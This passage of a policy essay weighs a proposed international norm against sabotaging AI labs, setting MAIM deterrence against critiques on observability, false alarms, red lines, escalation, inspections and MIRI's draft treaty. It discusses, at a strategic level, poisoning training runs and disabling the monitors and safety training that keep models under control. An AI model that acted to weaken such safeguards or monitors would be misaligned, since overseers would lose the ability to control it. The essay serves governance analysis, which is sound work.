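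| Consumer AI services | States should try to spare them | Protected if the public relies on them |
| Spying on labs | Necessary to judge the danger | Neither forbidden nor endorsed |

The norm conflicts seriously with preparing for sabotage, but it does not rule out all preparation. A military could write and test sabotage tools on its own machines without breaking the norm. But to use them quickly, it would probably need access to the rival's networks beforehand, and the sabotage clause forbids some of that access. Hendrycks and Khoja regard such preparation as routine, since cyber commands already have the job of finding ways to disrupt their rivals' technology. They are probably right about current practice, and that practice is part of the reason for having a norm.

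MAIM also reverses the usual advice on security. Delaney lists not pursuing SL5 among the policies that would suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. If a lab's defenses were weaker, rivals could see more of what it was doing and could stop it by hacking instead of bombing. But criminals and terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses.

States could also use poisoning and theft as deterrents. Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, to stop the US government from trusting its own models for sensitive work. Corrupting a model meant for the public would break the poisoning clause, but falsely claiming to have done so would not. A reader defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* said that stealing weights is arguably a form of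 sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. The espionage clause would let a government study the stolen weights but not pass them to a company.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that "norms will adapt to strategic realities", and that governments will accept sabotage once they understand the danger. They argue that pursuing total dominance can be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defense. Corn and Jensen, by contrast, thought AI research very unlikely to count as an armed attack, the usual legal condition for self-defense. The proposed norm's clause on responses preserves the right of self-defense, so a government that adopted Hendrycks and Khoja's view could endorse the norm and still claim that the clause allowed it to sabotage a rival's most advanced project.

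### Whether a rival can see the danger

A state that plans to stop dangerous projects has to recognize them. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons why this would be difficult.

Governments can count chips and data centers, but these are poor measures of progress that comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed much less money and computing power than its American competitors. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for foreign spies to understand it in time. The work is spread across many labs, with at least a dozen developing frontier models in the United States alone. Spying can also increase tension, because an agent who can measure a lab's progress can often steal its methods.

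Analysts could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The AI Frontiers essay gives a hypothetical example in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. They could also miss a powerful new model design that needed no unusual equipment. A lab's government might also spread false information to make the lab's progress look slower.

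Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A frightened government might attack on bad intelligence even if no one had named the strategy. They add that MAIM would help by giving governments a reason to accept inspections.

The first part of this reply is fair, but a government that has already prepared its attacks can act on a mistake sooner. The second part is circular, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors stopping advanced AI development much earlier, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. But without inspections it cannot tell which projects are dangerous, so it does not know when to carry out the threat. It could threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, but that would look much more like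 blackmail.

### How often sabotage would hit a safe project

Even good intelligence can produce many false alarms when dangerous projects are rare. Suppose a government assesses 1,000 foreign AI projects, of which 50 are dangerous, and sabotages every project it judges dangerous. If its analysts recognize 90 percent of the dangerous projects but misjudge 10 percent of the safe ones, the government will sabotage 45 dangerous projects and 95 safe ones. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rates.

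| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Left alone | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 acts of sabotage, 95 (about two thirds) hit safe projects. The analysts are right far more often than wrong, but they assess 19 safe projects for every dangerous one, so a small error rate in assessing safe projects produces most of the attacks. No country has 1,000 frontier projects, but the proportion does not depend on the total. With a dozen projects, the government would sabotage about one safe project in each round of assessments.

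Analysts would have to be much more accurate for nine in ten attacks to hit dangerous projects. With the same detection rate, they could misjudge only about 0.5 percent of the safe ones. The share of attacks that hit safe projects also depends on how common dangerous projects are. If half of all projects were dangerous, only one attack in ten would hit a safe one, even at the original error rates.

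A supporter of MAIM could answer that a state acting on a false alarm would start with a mild operation, such as slowing a training run, and could stop once it learned more. That would reduce the harm from each mistake. But a lab that found hostile code in its cluster would not know that the attacker meant to stop there, and might reasonably fear that the attacks would escalate.

### Vague red lines

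Deterrence usually requires a red line, an act that both sides know will bring a response. MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence to succeed, and three are about this line. The rival must be unable to do what the deterring state wants to prevent without crossing the line, the deterring state must be able to monitor whether the rival crosses it, and both sides must understand where it is. For the other four, the deterring state must be both able and willing to carry out its threat, the threatened harm must outweigh the rival's gain, and the rival must take harms and benefits into account.

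Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors, as a red line. MIRI objects that this line comes very late, when the rival may be close to a decisive advantage. The line is also easy to approach in small steps, because each new model can do a little more of the researchers' work. An earlier line would be hard to draw around research alone, since a model that programs better for ordinary customers is also likely to be better at building AI. Even the developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and its abilities can grow after training as people give it better tools.

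Wildeford and Delaney contrast progress toward superintelligence with a nuclear launch, which is an unmistakable event. They ask at what point China would be entitled to respond if the United States moved toward superintelligence gradually.

Hendrycks and Khoja think their critics demand too much precision about what would trigger sabotage. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments could likewise leave the threshold for sabotage vague at first and clarify it through regular talks. If the talks failed, the rival would learn from the early stages of sabotage that it had gone too far.

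The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. A government knows whether it has shut down a foreign grid, but it may not know that its companies have automated so much research that a rival feels threatened. Covert sabotage is also a poor way to send a message, because it works best when the victim does not notice it. The fast16 malware corrupted calculations for years without indicating what its makers wanted the victims to stop. A state could reveal its role afterward, but it would then lose the deniability that made the early stages less risky.

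### Sabotage that may only delay

One of the earliest criticisms came from RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary of March 13, 2025. They argued that a threat of sabotage might not stop a determined rival even if the rival believed it, because a state that halts its own program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged.

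If sabotage would succeed three times out of four, a government that continues its AI project still has a one-in-four chance of getting superintelligence first, compared with no chance if it halts. Continuing is therefore better unless the money wasted on the project matters a great deal or sabotage brings some further harm.

Successful sabotage may also achieve less than it seems to. MIRI points out that developers can restore weights saved before an attack, and that even Stuxnet left most of its targets working. In the war games its author had seen, covert sabotage by the United States and China slowed both countries' AI work but stopped neither, though the author concedes that the sample was small. Mazarr, recalling the RAND commentary, says neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

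MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which threatens to make a project fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens some other loss. If sabotage cannot reliably make a project fail, a state would have to threaten punishment instead, for example by attacking targets unrelated to AI. That policy is much more dangerous than the one MAIM's supporters prefer.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. The threat could steer a rival away from the riskiest methods, above all an intelligence recursion. It could also force the rival to spend money on defenses instead of research. And if the rival hardened its data centers and refused every request for talks or inspections, other governments would have better evidence of its intentions.

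This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it gives up some of the original argument. MAIM was supposed to restrain states by making them expect their projects to fail. A rival that expects to lose only a few weeks has less reason to hold back. Thiergart conjectures that a lab knocked out for days or weeks might never catch up, which would make even a short delay a serious threat. But governments that believed this would also treat a brief attack as a possible strategic defeat and be more likely to retaliate.

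### Escalation and the nuclear comparison

The United States said in a 2018 policy review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney infer that this could deter a rival from sabotaging an American project, because the rival might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If the rival attacked anyway, it could start the war that MAIM is meant to prevent. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity and could easily misread it.

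A game-theory paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), shows why nuclear deterrence is more stable. Suppose a state is considering a nuclear first strike. Let p be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage the state suffers if it does not, and I the cost of trying. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than V, where:

V = (I + (1 − p) × D) ÷ p

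If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 122. At a 10 percent chance, the prize must exceed 9,100. Submarines and hidden missiles keep the chance of success very low, so both sides are safer waiting. The paper assumes that the first state to build human-level AI would dominate the other completely. The loser could not retaliate, so waiting would not be safe and each side would have a reason to move first.

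Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. A state would act before its rival finished an AI project, so it would not need to survive an attack and strike back. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. Mazarr objects to this very difference, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully, while MAIM makes the first strike a permanent policy.

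Iran is also a weak precedent for the hardest case, sabotage of an American or Chinese project, because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Such sabotage would mean attacking a nuclear power over something its government considered vital. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that fear of superintelligence could lead to such an attack even without MAIM, but they have not shown that planning for one makes it less likely. Escalating in stages and holding regular talks could prevent some misunderstandings, but malicious code already inside a rival's data centers could cause others.

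MAIM is more persuasive as a prediction of what states will do than as advice about what they should do. A government that feared for its survival might well ignore a voluntary norm, but that does not mean states should prepare for sabotage now or leave their own labs easy to attack.

### Proposals to rely on resilience instead

In more recent work at RAND, Mazarr takes the opposite approach to stability, proposing that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. This is close to a two-country version of the norm. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for a promise to be enough, so his strategy also includes better intelligence on rivals' AI work, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience. For resilience, companies would disperse and harden their data centers, and society would prepare for attacks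 by people using AI.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare for sudden advances in a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Its goal is to avoid disaster and keep future leaders' options open, whichever country is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it.

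Both strategies fit the norm much better than MAIM does, since a resilient state has less to fear from a rival's progress and less reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja would object that a secretive race between heavily defended projects would cause panic, because neither side could see or stop what the other was doing. The better intelligence Mazarr calls for would partly address this objection, but good defenses against theft also keep out spies whose reports might reassure their own government.

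Mazarr's case depends heavily on his view that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single advance would give one country control over the others. If AI systems that improve themselves produced a sudden jump instead, countries would find it much harder to keep a promise not to interfere.

### Warning time if AI research is automated in 2027

Some forecasts put the arrival of superintelligence as early as 2027, according to the AI Frontiers essay. If those forecasts are right, and labs automate AI research first, the red line Hendrycks proposed could be months away. Governments would have very little time to agree on what the red line means, and even less to develop the inspection tools that are supposed to make MAIM stable.

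Forecasts differ on how long a rival would have to react after a lab crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty of time to react. MIRI thinks it could be too short for anyone to respond. The AI Frontiers essay also mentions an older scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the transition takes minutes, hours or days.

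Sabotage may come too late if automated research moves quickly. Suppose an intelligence agency needs ten weeks to detect and confirm that a foreign lab has automated its research, leaders need two weeks to decide what to do, and saboteurs need two more to act. If the research takes six months, the attack comes with about 12 weeks to spare. If it takes one month, the lab finishes before the agency confirms that the research has begun.

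A government could gain time by keeping access inside foreign labs, so that it could act within days of a decision, but the ban on pre-positioning is meant to limit this. The government could also attack at an earlier sign of danger, such as a large new cluster or a model that does most of a lab's programming. At that stage a smaller share of projects would be dangerous, so more of its attacks would hit safe ones.

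## Whether one text can allow both protection and deterrence

A government that wants to keep the option of sabotaging a rival's most dangerous project cannot promise to leave every AI project alone. It could still promise to spare some projects, to attack only under agreed conditions, or to avoid certain kinds of attack. Any of these promises could be the basis for a compromise, but states would judge each one differently depending on whether they lead in AI, trail, or host other countries' data centers.

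### Why leaders want protection and followers want the threat

The state with the best labs has the most to lose from theft and sabotage. Gekker and colleagues want the United States to deter both. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A ban on sabotage would help protect that lead without limiting how fast American labs could move.

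For a state that is behind, the same ban removes a way to slow the leading state. Sabotage may take fewer resources than catching up, and the threat of it may bring the leading state to negotiate. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a government that expected a rival to use powerful AI to threaten its survival might risk even nuclear war to prevent that. The leading state can promise not to use AI this way. But penalties for breaking the promise that seem large today may mean little once AI has made that state far more powerful, and its future leaders may have different aims.

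The follower may not need to trust the leader fully, however. It may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the leader will get it, or that the leader would abuse it. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that these doubts make reassurance easier, because the leader only has to convince the follower that attacking is worse than waiting.

A state's interest in the norm would also change if it gained or lost the lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. With so short a lead, neither government can be sure whether it will be ahead or behind when the norm is tested. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a different change, in which better defenses make covert sabotage infeasible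 and deterrence depends on threatened missile strikes. The state that is behind would then lose little by giving up cyber sabotage, but the danger of war would be greater.

A third state that hosts data centers mainly wants to keep its services running and avoid an attack over someone else's model. It may have little control over the rivalry behind such an attack. For example, AsiaOne reports that on November 16 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

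### Protecting public services but not frontier training

This compromise would spare hospitals and banks while leaving a rival free to stop a dangerous training run (the wording of this and the three later texts is the author's illustration):

> States should not conduct or knowingly support cyber operations that disrupt AI services the public relies on. This commitment does not cover the training of new frontier models.

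The same chips can train models and run them, but there may be a way to separate the two uses. According to Scher and colleagues, training with 2025 methods requires much faster connections between chips than inference does. A company could therefore link the chips in one hall with slow cables, which would effectively limit them to running finished models. The company could then no longer move those chips freely between uses, and foreign governments would need some way to check the cables.

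Slow cables would not stop anyone from using models to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgment is out of date, because labs now use their models for a growing share of the work of building new ones. A data hall that could not train a model might still run thousands of copies of one doing AI research. Scher and colleagues also concede that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking what an existing one is being used for.

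Suppose 80 percent of the chips in a data center hall serve customers and 20 percent run research agents. If serving customers protects the whole hall, the leader can shelter its research there. If the research removes that protection, a rival is allowed to cut off the customers. The text makes sense only if it protects the service rather than the chips, so that an attacker may stop the research agents but must keep the service running. An attacker might be able to do that by breaking into the software, but not by shutting down the cooling, which would stop both.

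The compromise therefore works as a duty to spare bystanders, but it cannot divide the AI industry into protected and unprotected buildings. The leader would gain protection for its customers but not for its next model. The follower would keep most of its ability to threaten the leader and gain protection for its own services. A host state could cite the text if its hospitals lost service, but any training hall on its territory would be an accepted target. It might respond by refusing to host training halls or by requiring them to have separate power and cooling.

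### Protecting only projects open to inspection

A text could instead make protection the reward for openness:

> States should not sabotage an AI project that accepts the inspections set out in the annex, unless inspectors find that it exceeds the agreed limits. A project that refuses inspection does not have this protection.

This would repair a weakness in MAIM, which relies on threats to obtain inspections even though states need inspections to know whom to threaten. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that a standoff based on sabotage can be stable only if states detect and stop dangerous work faster than a rival can finish it in secret. They suggest that countries agree to mutual monitoring, as in the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed reconnaissance flights over members' territory.

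Scher and colleagues write that inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of a company's declared work to check whether the results match. If a government suspected a hidden project, inspectors could demand access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

Under the draft, a surprise inspection needs consensus in an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so each could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Conditional protection handles refusal better, because a state may keep inspectors out but loses its protection if it does.

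Inspectors could also learn trade secrets, or details of the cooling and network systems that would help a saboteur. Chips that report their own use securely would reduce the need for visits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good versions of such chips would take two to five years to develop, but that less secure ones would be possible in months. They think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but smaller projects could more easily stay hidden.

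The text still needs "agreed limits", because if openness alone earned protection, a leader could openly race toward superintelligence and nobody could stop it. If a bad inspection finding ends the protection, a lab close to a breakthrough has reason to refuse inspection first. That refusal would at least warn its rivals, who can't count on any warning now.

Inspections would require the leader to give up secrecy, and it would accept them only if it feared sabotage more than revealing its methods. The follower would get much better information but would have to open its own labs. China would also want a say in the rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has written that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina. A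 state that hosts a foreign lab's campus could use inspections to show that the campus was harmless, but it could lose protection if the lab's home government refused to let foreign inspectors in.

This compromise comes closest of the four to serving both purposes because it makes protection depend on something rivals can check. It is also the furthest from current practice, since no frontier lab is known to admit a rival government's inspectors.

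### Letting parties act against a violator

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes much further than a norm on hacking. It would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. It would ban training that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a limit that existing models had passed by 2025. DeepSeek's R1, for example, used about four times that many. Companies could keep running old models under supervision.

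An article on "Protective Actions" sets out how parties may enforce the halt.

| Question | Answer in the draft |
|---|---|
| Who may act? | Any single party |
| Against whom? | Any state or other actor, including states that never joined or have withdrawn |
| On what grounds? | "Credible evidence" of prohibited work toward superintelligence, or of an imminent intention to begin it |
| By what means? | Cyber sabotage, seizing chips, disabling facilities or military strikes |
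| What comes first? | Steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies |
| Who reviews the action? | The executive council, afterward |

The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacker should limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives hospitals only weak protection. The attacker should also explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, either at the start or as soon as security permits. Other parties agree not to retaliate against an action that meets these terms. If the council later finds that the attack was unjustified, it can call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against the attacker.

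So the draft does not replace unilateral sabotage with a collective decision. One government can judge the evidence, attack, and face review later. A text that did require a decision first might read:

> Parties should not sabotage an AI project unless the council has found that it violates the agreed limits and that milder measures have failed. Neither the accused State nor its accuser votes on this finding. Any sabotage should stop once the violation ends.

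The draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself and one day to admit inspectors once the council has approved a visit. Together, these deadlines add up to six days, plus the time the council takes to deliberate. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling.

Voting is the harder problem because, in a council of two, an accused state that can vote can block any action against itself, and if it can't vote, its accuser decides alone. The council would need several other members whose votes both powers trusted. The draft allows the council to expand, and states that host data centers would be natural candidates.

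Attacks on states that never joined are harder to justify than attacks on parties, which have at least agreed to the rules. The draft relies on the right of self-defense, but Corn and Jensen doubted that AI research could trigger that right. Many UN members would see the draft as a license for the United States and China to bomb anyone else's data centers. Scher and colleagues cite precedents that include Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These would not reassure those members, because in each case powerful states attacked a weaker one.

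Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would end the American lead in AI, so the United States, as the leader, would give up the most. In return it would have some assurance that nobody could overtake it in secret. The follower would gain a freeze on the leader's progress and a recognized right to enforce it, but it would have to stop too. A host state would have good reason to join, because the draft presumes that chip sales to members will be approved and sales to outsiders denied.

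The draft's notes also mention, but do not adopt, the idea of moving important AI infrastructure into third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. A host would gain investment and influence, but it would also be agreeing in advance to an attack on its own territory.

### Forbidding only attacks on a model's safeguards

Labs train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run monitoring systems that watch for misbehavior. An attacker who weakened either could leave a powerful model running with fewer limits, which might harm the attacker's own country as well. A minimal text would forbid only this:

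> States should not remove or weaken the safety training of another State's AI models, or disable the systems that monitor how those models behave. This also applies to operations with another purpose if the State conducting them could have foreseen the result.

No state or researcher is publicly known to have proposed such a rule, but the two main powers have made statements that support it. Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen on November 19 that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne. A government that wants AI under human control has little reason to disable a rival's means of controlling it, although neither statement was about sabotage.

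The rule would be hard to apply. A saboteur who corrupts training data to make a model less capable might also make it less safe, and could not reliably test the result in advance. The word "foreseen" would therefore prohibit much of the poisoning that a deterrence strategy might use, though not deleting weights or cutting power. Intruders also commonly switch off security logs to avoid detection. The rule should not treat that as an attack on safeguards, but a lab may use the same system to monitor its network and its models, so switching it off could also disable a safeguard.

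Sabotage that the norm permits could still make a model more dangerous. A lab that loses three weeks to an attack may shorten its safety tests to make up the time, and no wording of the norm can prevent that.

The leader would gain the least from this compromise, since a rival could still wreck its training run. The follower would give up a method it should seldom want to use. A host state would remain exposed to attacks on power and cooling, although its people would be a little safer from a damaged model running nearby. This text would cover too little to serve as the whole norm, but states could add it to any other compromise, or agree on it when they can agree on nothing else.

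### What the US–China talks have covered

Any of these texts would need support from the United States and China. The two governments began a new AI dialogue in 2026, which they agreed to set up after Trump's visit to China in May. The previous round, in May 2024, led to a joint position later that year on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. According to aisafetychina, Bessent said the new talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

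On September 20 Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described an exchange during that month's trade negotiations as the first AI dialogue between the two countries. When Xi visited Washington a few days later, both governments endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel. The next exchange was scheduled for November and would cover the risks and benefits of AI, according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

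Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Public accounts of the summit do not make clear whether the November session took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

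No public account of the talks mentions attacks on AI labs, model weights or data centers. The subject may have come up in private, and Cai has suggested critical-infrastructure protection as a topic. The incident channel is the most likely way for the subject to enter the talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and a lab whose monitoring suddenly failed might likewise suspect an attack by a rival. Before agreeing to use the channel in such cases, the two governments would have to discuss what counts as an attack on a lab.

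The talks also serve deterrence. Former American officials say the talks give Washington insight into China's AI advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That knowledge could calm exaggerated fears of a Chinese breakthrough, but it would also help anyone planning to sabotage China's AI development.
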